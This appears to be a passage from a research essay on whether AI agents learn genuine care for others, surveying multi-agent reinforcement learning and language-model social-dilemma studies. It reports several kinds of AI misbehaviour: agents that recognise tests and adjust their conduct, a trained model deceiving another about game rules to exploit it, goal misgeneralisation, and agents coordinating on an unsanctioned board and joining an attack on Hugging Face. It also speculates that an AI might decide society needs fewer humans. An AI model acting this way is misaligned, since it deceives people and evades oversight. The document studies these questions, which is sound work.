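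A cook who keeps handing onions to a colleague may enjoy handing them over, or she may want the colleague to have the pleasure of finishing a soup. We can't tell which by watching only this pair. If she hands just as many onions to a colleague who takes no pleasure in finishing a soup, she probably does it for her own enjoyment.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that an observer can recover every agent's λ exactly from equilibrium play if each agent appears in two groups and the groups behave differently enough. They tested two inference methods on random three-player games with four agents, which allows four possible groups. On a scale where random guessing gives an error of 1, their main method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with recordings from all four groups and 0.352 with the same number of recordings from a single group. The other method gained much less from the additional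 groups, with errors of 0.040 and 0.059 respectively.

Each simulated agent knew what the others wanted and had a fixed level of concern for them, λ, whoever they were. The model therefore cannot represent an agent whose kindness depends on how its partner behaves. It would also assign a value of λ to an agent that acted out of habit. An observer can use the model to measure concern for others only after ruling out reciprocity and habit by other means.

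### Goals that come apart after training

Motives that produce the same behaviour in training can produce different behaviour when conditions change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a single-player video game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

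Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal test compares how well two hypotheses explain the agent's path, that it was pursuing some goal or that it was following a policy that doesn't aim at anything. On a small grid, the test gave a policy that kept walking to the goal's old location a probability above 0.99 of being goal-directed. It gave a probability of 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. In a social test, the same distinction separates an agent that pursues something other than its co-player's welfare from one that doesn't know how to help.

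In another experiment, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a different game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became more plentiful than chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. They had learned to pursue keys, a means to the reward, much as an agent might learn to pursue clean tiles.

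Success rates alone may not show whether a disposition is internal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, which might suggest that it had learned to pursue coins to some extent. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A helper's score needs a similar comparison with an agent that ignores others, because the other player will sometimes reach its goal without help.

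Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2 per cent of training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere. The equivalent in the boulder game would be to vary the other player's destination. But cases in which agents have already earned rewards can no longer serve as a test, so an experimenter has to hold some back from training.

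### Withdrawing the incentive

When an agent's weights are frozen, withdrawing an incentive is informative only if the agent can detect the change and respond to it. Even a fixed set of rules can do both. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) simulated ten agents that followed written rules, and their cooperation collapsed after punishment was disabled at step 15. This run was only a check that the simulation worked as expected, so it isn't evidence about learned dispositions.

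Agents that learn in context are more interesting subjects because they can adapt with their weights frozen. Weis and colleagues note that foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, also learn in context and train on varied tasks. If such a model keeps cooperating after it has had a chance to learn that nobody will punish or repay it, that is evidence of persistence.

If the agents keep learning after the incentive is removed, the game has to favour defection from that point, so that cooperation can't persist as a self-enforcing equilibrium. Cooperation will then eventually fade in almost any agent, so how quickly it fades is more informative than whether it fades.

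An agent might keep cleaning the river after the reward for it ends simply because it learns slowly. To check this, an experimenter could also reward the agent for something pointless, such as touching a red tile, until it did this as reliably as it cleaned, and then withdraw both rewards. If the two behaviours faded equally fast, slow learning alone would explain why the cleaning persisted. If the cleaning lasted much longer, something else would have to be supporting it, though this might be the apples that the agent later ate.

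The experimenter could also restore the incentive and measure how fast the behaviour returns. Psychologists use the term "savings" for relearning something faster than it was first learned, which suggests that a trace of it had survived. The players in Baumann's planner experiment couldn't show savings, because each stored only a single number. Once that number had fallen back to its starting value, a formerly cooperative player was identical to a new one. A neural network can retain more, but it may retain only a skill. A cleaner that relearns fast may have kept the ability to find the river and aim its beam, but no tendency to do this for others. Its relearning speed should therefore be compared with that of an agent that had learned the same skill for another purpose.

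### Unfamiliar co-players

Agents that train together may cooperate only because they have adapted to one another's behaviour. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for this. Each test scenario combines a game with a "background population" of agents that the tested agents have never encountered. The tested agents can train on the game without limit beforehand, but they can't learn during the test. The first version had 21 games, with two to sixteen players, and about 85 scenarios.

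In some scenarios, a few tested agents join a majority of strangers, and in others a few strangers join a majority of tested agents. Other scenarios use copies of one trained policy for every player, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Some strangers use conditional strategies. In Clean Up, for example, one agent cleans only when others do.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that shared rewards among the players during training. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In Stag Hunt, two of the prosocial versions scored about as well as their selfish counterparts when they played each other, but with strangers their scores fell closer to those of random play. They had learned only how to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly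 better than random.

Melting Pot's main score is the wrong measure of disposition because it measures the tested agents' own rewards. An altruist that keeps helping a defector will score badly even though its disposition is intact. The rewards of the strangers it plays with are a better measure of help, and these were higher on average when the tested agents were prosocial. The exceptions were mainly games in which the prosocial agents had never learned the task well enough to be useful partners. These higher rewards are good evidence that the agents' help extended to new individuals, but not that it would persist, because their policies were frozen during testing.

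*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in several games, including Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma and, this time, Stag Hunt. The study changed both the training set-up and the scenarios, so the different result in Stag Hunt has no obvious single cause.

Melting Pot usually scores random play as 0 and an agent trained directly on the test scenario as 1, which can be misleading. In Coins, random play did so badly that every trained agent looked successful, although inspection showed that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way.

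*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents to adjust to unfamiliar partners in Clean Up, Stag Hunt and other Melting Pot games, but adapting well is not the same as having a prosocial disposition.

### New games, hidden choices and higher prices

Testing a model in a new game can show whether a disposition extends beyond the actions that training rewarded. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes such tests on a smaller version of a language model trained on collective reward. In a public-goods game, each agent decides how much of its money to contribute to a common pool. Without punishment, the model contributed 81 per cent on average at training step 100 but only 31 per cent at step 150, and it had only partly recovered by step 200. With a punishment stage, it contributed 94 to 97 per cent throughout,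 so an experimenter who tested only that version would have missed the drop.

After step 100, the model also chose the stag less and less often in a stag hunt and reasoned more about the safety of the guaranteed payoff. A player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator in that game, so this decline looks more like a loss of trust than a rise in greed. Using more than one game helped because lower contributions alone could have had either cause.

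*CoopEval* (2026) is motivated by the concern that models made more prosocial by simple means may not stay prosocial as they face real incentives and grow more capable. It tests six language models in four one-shot dilemmas, combined with four kinds of mechanism for sustaining cooperation. Crossing models, games and mechanisms can help to show whether cooperation depends on the model, the game or the incentive.

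Hiding an agent's choices removes both reputation and punishment. In Cleanup, an experimenter could cover part of the river with fog that stops other agents from seeing or tagging the cleaner. An agent that cleaned for its reputation would stop cleaning there, while an altruistic or habitual cleaner would continue. But the agent has to know what fog does and, as with marked co-players, learning this by trial and error in Cleanup would train it to fail the test. It could instead learn about fog in an unrelated game, such as one where fog hides it from a predator. It would then have to apply that knowledge to the river, which would be hard for a small policy trained in gridworlds.

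An experimenter can measure how much an agent cares about its partner's payoff by raising T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. In a single round against a cooperator, with R = 3 and S = 0, an agent that gives its partner's payoff weight w cooperates as long as T is no more than 3 + 3w. If the experimenter raises T in small steps, the altruist with w = 0.75 should switch to defection just above 5.25. The habitual agent never switches, and neither would an agent that cooperated on principle however high T went, so the experimenter would have to swap the cooperate and defect buttons to distinguish those two.

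Judging an agent's concern for others by the size of the temptation it resists is misleading in a continuing game. The reciprocator keeps cooperating with a grim-trigger partner until the temptation payoff, T, reaches 21, because defecting would reduce its later rewards so much. It would therefore rank far above the altruist on this test.

### Agents that don't know how to help

An agent that fails a test may lack the skill rather than the motive. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) studies a task in which an agent that has opened its own door has to drop the key so that others can open theirs. When the researchers added a reward for dropping the key at the right moment, groups succeeded sooner, but even the best agents still struggled. An agent that keeps the key may therefore look selfish when it has only failed to learn to drop it.

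If an agent doesn't help others, a matching task in which it helps itself would separate a lack of skill from a lack of disposition to help. An agent that clears boulders from its own path but leaves them in another player's way has the skill. It might still not have noticed that the other player was stuck, which is hard to establish without examining its network.

### Looking inside the agent

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. In Yoshida and Man's food-passing game, a researcher could try to predict the partner's hunger from the activity of the possessor's network. If no probe succeeds, the possessor is probably not responding to hunger. If one succeeds, the network contains the information but may not use it. To find out, the researcher could alter the activity so that the network represents a well-fed partner as hungry,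 and see whether the possessor passes more food.

Probes can also seem to find a representation that the network lacks. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examined agents in environments with hidden states. Probes on the agents' own play identified 106 cases in which a network failed to represent the hidden state. Probes on random play confirmed 102 of these and found ten more. In those ten, the first probe had seemed to succeed because the agent visited a narrow range of situations. The same could easily happen with a cooperative agent, which seldom sees a filthy river or a starving partner.

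Interpretability research on groups of agents has mostly dealt with coordination. For example, *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extracts "cooperation concepts" from teams playing the combat game StarCraft. In one episode, these concepts linked each agent's contribution to factors such as its health and its distance from the enemy. This helps explain how a team works, but not why an agent would give up reward to help another. Nobody seems to have published a detailed search for motives inside agents trained in games such as Cleanup or Harvest.

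The closest work concerns language models. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divides 100 units of money in the Dictator game. The model gave away 49.1 per cent on average when the prompt called it a generous decision maker, 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it selfish, and 46.4 per cent when the prompt used neither word. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, and found 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts.

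Zhang and colleagues then kept the generous prompt but set some of these features to the values they had under the selfish one. Changing the features most associated with multi-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, while changing the same number of features chosen at random from those without a clear association reduced it by 0.6 points. They also combined the differences into one direction and pushed the model's activity along it in other games. In the Trust game, an investor hands over money that the other player may partly return. The model's average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent, and fell to 2.8 per cent when they pushed the other way. Its answers to three numerical puzzles hardly changed.

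These interventions show that some of the same internal features influence giving in several games, which no behavioural test could show. But the researchers found the features by changing one word in a prompt, so they may be what the model uses to play a generous or selfish character. The generous direction also seems to represent something other than pure concern for the other player, possibly equal division. Pushing the model in that direction raised the lowest offer it would accept in the Ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. A player that cared only about how much each of them received would accept any offer.

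A model's writing is an unreliable guide to its motives. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), pushing a model towards altruism made both its language and its choices more generous. A strong push in the opposite direction unexpectedly raised its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games, but this reversal was less clear when another model rated how altruistic the first model sounded. Single neurons can also be misleading. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both competitive sports and strategic competition, and so might respond to the Prisoner's Dilemma regardless of the situation's moral content.

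Correctly interpreting one part of an agent may not be enough to predict what the agent does. Langosco's CoinRun agents had a critic, which estimated future reward, and an actor, which chose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. Similarly, a critic in Cleanup could closely track co-players' meals while the actor only followed brown water.

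### Agents that recognise a test

A capable agent may realise that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often understood their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. In each of six models, the best probe, given one prompt of each kind, would pick out the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. According to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), larger models detect tests better, and the improvement follows a power law.

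If a model recognises that it is being tested and expects to benefit from good conduct in tests, it has an incentive to cooperate even when the game is designed to offer none. Its cooperation then fails the condition of no expected payoff. A model that recognises a test could also treat the game as an exercise in strategy and defect in order to win, which would be weak evidence about how it treats people.

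The probes show only that a model's activity differs between the two kinds of prompt. The difference might come from the style of the prompts, and it might not affect what the model does. A researcher could check by keeping the game's payoffs fixed and altering the activity that the probe uses, so that the model represents the same game as more or less like a test. If the model cooperated less when it represented the game as real, some of its cooperation would have depended on representing the game as a test.

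## Language models trained in social games

A network that learns to play Cleanup starts with random weights, so any tendency to help must come from the game. Before a language model plays its first round, its developers have already trained it to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, including many stories about people keeping promises, helping strangers and betraying friends. In later training, called post-training, they reward it for answers that people or other models rate as helpful, honest and harmless. If the model then cooperates in a social dilemma, it may have learned to do so entirely from this earlier training.

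If a language model cooperates before it is trained on a game's incentives, it inherited that behaviour from earlier training, but it hasn't necessarily internalised it. The model may be repeating the usual answer to a well-known game, or being polite because it was trained as an assistant. Experimenters can disguise the game to see whether the model still cooperates, and train it under new incentives to see how much of the original behaviour remains.

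Language also removes an obstacle to testing. A gridworld agent has to learn by trial and error that a co-player can't retaliate, but a language model can be told that there will be no second round. It can respond to this information without any change to its weights, though the model may take the statement as a sign that it is being tested.

### Cooperation without training in the game

Models often cooperate in repeated games that nobody trained them to play. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were at least as cooperative as a typical person over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4 was less forgiving. After the other player defected once, it defected in every later round, even if that player went back to cooperating. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applied an earlier study's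 protocol to four newer models from three companies, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

*CoopEval*, by contrast, found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot games, whether or not they reasoned in writing before answering. This suggests that much of the cooperation in repeated games depends on there being future rounds. The evidence would be stronger if the studies had used the same models for both kinds of game, with otherwise identical prompts.

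*The Memory Curse* (2026) tested seven models on four social dilemmas, with two or three copies of a model playing each game. It varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80, but not the chance of another round, which they knew was very high, typically 99 per cent. Players cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. Incentives don't easily explain this, because tit-for-tat needs only one remembered round, and remembering more doesn't make defection more rewarding. A longer record may just keep old defections in view, which would strongly affect a player as unforgiving as GPT-4. *Coopshift* (2026) reports that post-training amplifies the effect, so we can't assume that assistant training always makes a model more cooperative.

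Two studies from 2024 found large differences between models. In GovSim, a simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, groups of models drew on a shared stock, such as fish in a lake, and all but the most capable models failed to sustain it. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied cultural evolution in the Donor Game, in which agents choose how much of their resources to give to others. Each new generation of agents could read the strategies of the most successful agents in the previous one. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than populations of GPT-4o. Neither study changed the models' weights, and the models are now old, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) still builds on GovSim.

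Telling a model that a choice is a moral one doesn't reliably change what it does. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public-goods games where a moral norm conflicted with their self-interest. The models often failed to follow the norm even when the prompt made the moral context explicit, particularly when following it would have reduced their payoff.

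The Concordia contest tested cooperation in scenes closer to everyday life. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings played entirely in text. Friends choose a pub, merchants haggle, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants play small games such as Chicken. All 25 teams' agents ran on Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. The teams could not retrain it and wrote only the surrounding code, which controlled things like what the model read and remembered. The organisers then put the agents into 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar co-players.

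The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat the "rational agent" baseline. Scenes that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted their code too closely to those scenarios.

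*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that such weak generalisation is to be expected if the agents were told their strategies rather than learning them, and calls for training in games where defection is rewarded. That may be right, but the contest had no trained agents for comparison. Smith and colleagues also found that agents got distracted and lost track of their goals, and often attribute these failures to the underlying model. An agent that can't stick to a plan will score badly even if it is willing to cooperate.

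### Training on the model's own payoff

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* whether inherited norms would keep a model from learning to defect. They disguised the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by leaving out its name and calling the actions A and B. Models from several families played against copies of themselves, and a policy-gradient method reinforced the actions that earned each player more.

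The models' average reward started above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it. The starting level is weak evidence of inherited cooperation, because players that chose A or B at random would also earn more than mutual defectors. Any cooperation the models started with disappeared during training that rewarded each player only for its own payoff.

The same happened in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, the coins are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, depending on a private rock-paper-scissors hand. Each player sends a message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Two players who always ask for all ten get five each, worth either 50 or 5 depending on the round, and average 27.5 per round. If the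 player who values the coins more always takes all ten, both players average 50.

After training, the agents told each other their hands honestly and then each asked for all the coins. Their honesty isn't strong evidence that a norm survived training, because a lie can't improve the split when both players ask for everything regardless of their hands.

Piche and colleagues next trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they had not trained on the game. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one. Sometimes it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. The larger model, set to low reasoning effort, accepted this and requested fewer coins, so at least part of its apparent generosity came from failing to detect false claims.

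### Training a model to reciprocate

To get cooperation that greedy players couldn't exploit, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a descendant of LOLA. An ordinary policy-gradient update weights each action by the agent's advantage, A¹, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. Advantage Alignment uses this weight instead:

A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

A²ₜ is the co-player's advantage, and the sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds. Suppose β and γ are both 1, and a generous action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its co-player. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +2, the weight is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and training reinforces the action. If they add up to −2, the weight is −5, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help only after it has done well, which in these games usually depends on how the co-player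 has behaved.

The researchers then froze the trained agents and changed their partners. In Trust-and-Split, they compared the trained agents with greedy agents, trained on their own reward, and altruistic agents, trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Altruistic | Altruistic | 49.9 | 49.9 |
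| Altruistic | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Altruistic | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The altruistic agents kept giving to greedy partners that earned almost three times as much as they did, even though the game revealed each partner's requests after every round. Their persistence is more informative than it would be if they couldn't see their losses. However, they had trained only with partners that shared their reward, so they had never needed to respond to greed. Their giving could be concern for the partner or a habit they had no reason to change during training.

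The Advantage Alignment agents were reciprocators. When the researchers trained new learners against frozen copies of them, the learners learned to cooperate, much as a new learner did against amTFT in Coins. The frozen agents also took some advantage of partners that never punished them, earning 134 to an unconditional cooperator's 102.7 in a similar game with hats, books and balls. They cooperated with unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this isn't evidence of restraint, because in that game a partner that always cooperates looks just like a reciprocator until someone defects against it.

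The agents' training used the co-player's advantages, but the finished agents cooperated without access to them. The games still lasted many rounds, though, and treating a partner well could benefit an agent. The method is also fragile. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and training a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down in all three runs. Removing the added term cut the average reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 2.96 to 1.0.

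Prompts could produce something like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the two splitting games. This is some evidence that learned strategies work better than ones described in a prompt. But the trained agents were tested on the kind of game they had trained on, so the comparison doesn't show that learning helps in unfamiliar situations.

### Rewards for moral play

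Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on two ethical theories. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, which amounts to a social preference with w = 1. The deontological reward was a penalty for breaking a rule against defecting on a partner that had just cooperated.

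The two rewards favour different conduct towards a defector. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a defector raises the total from 2 to 5, so a utilitarian agent should cooperate. The deontological penalty never applies to actions against a defector, so a deontological agent is free to retaliate.

Some models first learned a selfish strategy by training on their own payoffs, then unlearned it when trained with a moral reward. Their later cooperation can't simply be a tendency left intact from pretraining, since selfish training had already replaced it, but the moral reward may have revived that tendency instead of creating a new one. Comparing how fast these models and untrained networks learn to cooperate wouldn't show which happened, because a language model also learns the game itself much faster.

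Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other two-player games, and some of the moral strategies carried over. These tests show whether the strategies extend to other games, but they provide little evidence about whether the strategies persist without the moral reward, because the policy never observes its reward. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games are so similar to the training game that generalisation is difficult to prove.

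Tennant and colleagues also tested this more directly by swapping the meanings of the action labels, changing the order of the payoff table, and giving the models prompts without payoffs. These changes exposed limits to what the models had learned. A model that follows a label after its meaning changes is like the habitual agent that kept pressing the left-hand button. A game in which both players do best by "defecting" would be another good test, because a utilitarian agent should defect, while one that had learned only to prefer the cooperative action would not.

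Developers can also train such preferences without any reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices for two kinds of player in a Prisoner's Dilemma with sequential moves: a purely self-interested player and *homo moralis*, an economist's model of a person who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way. It then fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o to imitate each player. Both versions began with the same inherited norms, so a modest set of examples was enough to shift those norms either way.

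More training in social games doesn't necessarily make models kinder. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games like Avalon, in which some players hide their roles. The models became better at inferring those roles and predicting other players' decisions, but how their behaviour changed depended on the reward. An agent could use the same abilities to help people or to deceive them.

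### Wording, stakes and two buttons

If a model learned to cooperate from text, the wording of a game may affect its behaviour as much as the payoffs do. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested this by changing the language of the prompt and by multiplying all the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number. Multiplying the payoffs leaves the threshold (T − R) / (R − S) unchanged, so it makes no difference to a player that maximises its own expected payoff, or to an altruist with a fixed w. A model that behaved differently when the payoffs were multiplied would have to be responding to something else, perhaps to what large and small sums usually mean in human stories.

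In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for the AI company Softmax, Agarwal (2026) discusses a popular poll in which everyone presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Models that answered quickly often chose blue, while models that reasoned at length more often chose red, arguing that it guarantees survival whatever the others do. Agarwal calls the quick answer a "cached social policy", meaning a ready-made rule inherited from human culture. He also warns that small changes in wording can alter the models' answers.

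The choice of button is a poor measure of concern for others, because two equally altruistic voters could choose differently if they expect different numbers of blue votes. Suppose that a voter faces 100 others and thinks that every possible number of blue votes among them, from 0 to 100, is equally likely. If the voter presses blue, it dies if fewer than 50 others do the same, which has a probability of 50/101. Its vote changes the result only if exactly 50 others press blue, which has a probability of 1/101, but it then saves those 50 lives. The expected loss and gain are equal, so a voter that values a stranger's life as much as its own has no reason to prefer either button. Agarwal thinks red would still be the better choice under most expectations about how the others vote.

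Agarwal attributes the difference to training on mathematics and code, which the essay argues teaches models to ignore a problem's social framing and optimise. The abstract of *CoopEval* also mentions recent studies in which stronger reasoners cooperated less. But the models it tested defected in single-round games even without reasoning enabled, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Agarwal proposes training models among other reasoners so that they learn to "supercooperate", meaning to find and maintain forms of cooperation that hold up under incentives. The essay reports no results from this training. The next section covers Softmax's wider programme.

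### Stated reasons as evidence of motive

Researchers can ask a language model why it cooperated, which they can't do with an agent in Cleanup. But the model has learned from text how people justify both generous and selfish choices, so it could write a convincing defence of either. A tendency to write like a decent person may have produced both the cooperative answer and the fair-minded explanation for it.

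Models' statements about themselves carry some information about their behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied three sizes of GPT-4.1 that had become more harmful after fine-tuning on trivia or insecure code. The models' stated intentions and self-assessments changed with their behaviour, both when it became more harmful and when further training corrected it. This is good evidence that a model can report what it tends to do, but weaker evidence that it can report why. A model could know that it is likely to cooperate without knowing whether it would do so with a partner that could never reciprocate.

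An experimenter can also ask a model what it expects its partner to do and compare the answer with what the model then does, because a motive explains an action only together with beliefs. If a supposedly selfish model says that its partner will reward cooperation and then defects, either it does not hold that belief or it is not selfish.

Experimenters are safer treating a stated reason as a prediction to test. If a model's stated reason for cooperating is to avoid retaliation, it should defect when the prompt makes clear that retaliation is impossible. If its stated reason is that both players should do well, it should keep cooperating in that case, but switch to another action when the payoffs make that action better for both. A reason that correctly predicts choices across several such changes is more credible than one that only sounds sincere. Even then, the model may be choosing actions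 to match its stated reason, so the experimenter should also collect choices without asking for reasons first.

### Cooperation within a group

A model may also cooperate with some partners and not others. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites a preprint, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. If a model helps a partner because the two are alike, that similarity gives it no reason to help partners unlike itself.

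*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, so agents' willingness to make sacrifices for each other is no sign of goodwill towards outsiders.

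## Whether learning among others produces care for others

People learn to care about others partly by living with them, and some researchers hope that artificial agents will too. In the gridworld experiments, agents showed concern for others only when somebody had written it into their rewards, selected for it or given them an approving caregiver. The hope is that a rich enough social life could do this work by itself. For that to happen, five claims have to be true:

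1. Living among learners that depend on one another rewards cooperation.
2. Policies that value others are easier for training to find, or sturdier, than policies that calculate when cooperation pays.
3. Training settles on the policies that value others.
4. Their care extends from the co-players they trained with to human beings.
5. The care survives when the agent no longer needs anyone.

If each of the five claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 33 per cent chance that all five were true. These numbers are illustrative, but someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

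### Organic alignment

Softmax, the company that published Agarwal's essay on the two buttons, has based a research programme on this hope. Its April 2025 mission statement, *Align to flourish*, describes alignment between individuals in terms of shared fundamental goals. It calls alignment organic when individuals who depend on one another take on a larger goal, the healthy development and flourishing of their group. Its main example is the body, in which liver and muscle cells do different jobs but share the goal of the organism's flourishing, and together form a new individual with goals of its own.

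The company contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Hierarchical alignment fails when the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter, so it works best for weak systems, which need it least. An organically aligned agent keeps learning its role from the others, and Softmax expects it to get better at this as it becomes more capable.

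Softmax starts by studying how small groups of agents in simple games learn when to share goals and how to specialise. If this succeeds, each group will act as a single larger agent and train among other groups, and the process will repeat until the agents can align with humans. Agarwal proposes a similar approach for language models, called Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution, in which models would practise bargaining, delegating and repairing trust in environments where these things have real consequences. Agarwal compares this to programming, which models learned from reading code but did far more reliably once their training included running it.

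Agarwal treats ethics as a technology for cooperation. A useful norm makes its followers predictable, is simple enough for weaker agents to learn, and "does not require everyone to be a saint", because following it fits each agent's incentives. This is sensible engineering, but it weakens the link to care, because agents can follow a norm that fits their incentives without caring about anybody.

Caring about a group's flourishing, even sincerely, is different from caring about its members. A healthy body routinely kills cells it no longer needs. Similarly, an AI devoted to a society of humans and machines might decide that the society would flourish with fewer humans. Critics of Softmax have worried that such AIs would come to see people as parasites.

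Emmett Shear, Softmax's chief executive, accepts that organic alignment can fail. He compares its failures to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups, and he thinks a group needs something like an immune system in addition to well-meaning members. One critic replied that a cancer never becomes more capable than the body it came from, but an AI might surpass everyone who could restrain it.

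### What interdependence rewards

Agents that depend on one another have a reason to cooperate if they can achieve more together, as the wolves in Wolfpack could. The agents in Harvest also depended on one another, since any of them could help ruin the orchard, but they learned to shoot each other. In Oasis, two agents seem to have allied against a third. Interdependence rewards cooperation only in some environments, so designers would have to choose one where it does.

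The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo expects competition to matter a great deal in any environment rich enough to produce general intelligence. In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), he considers agents whose tasks get harder as the agents around them improve. Even if these agents were rewarded only for gathering virtual food, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate and form coalitions to get more of it. He therefore expects most of their behaviour to depend little on the exact reward function.

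Such agents would also develop what Ngo calls core motivations, goals that were useful in almost every situation they met during training. His examples are gathering resources and building coalitions. An agent can want allies without wanting them to do well, and a coalition often gains by excluding somebody. Agarwal similarly concedes that multicellular life and human societies, the natural examples that inspire Softmax, have also produced cancer, slavery and factory farming, and that AIs in a multi-agent world might learn to defect and conceal their motives faster than others learn to catch them.

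### Why sincerity might beat calculation

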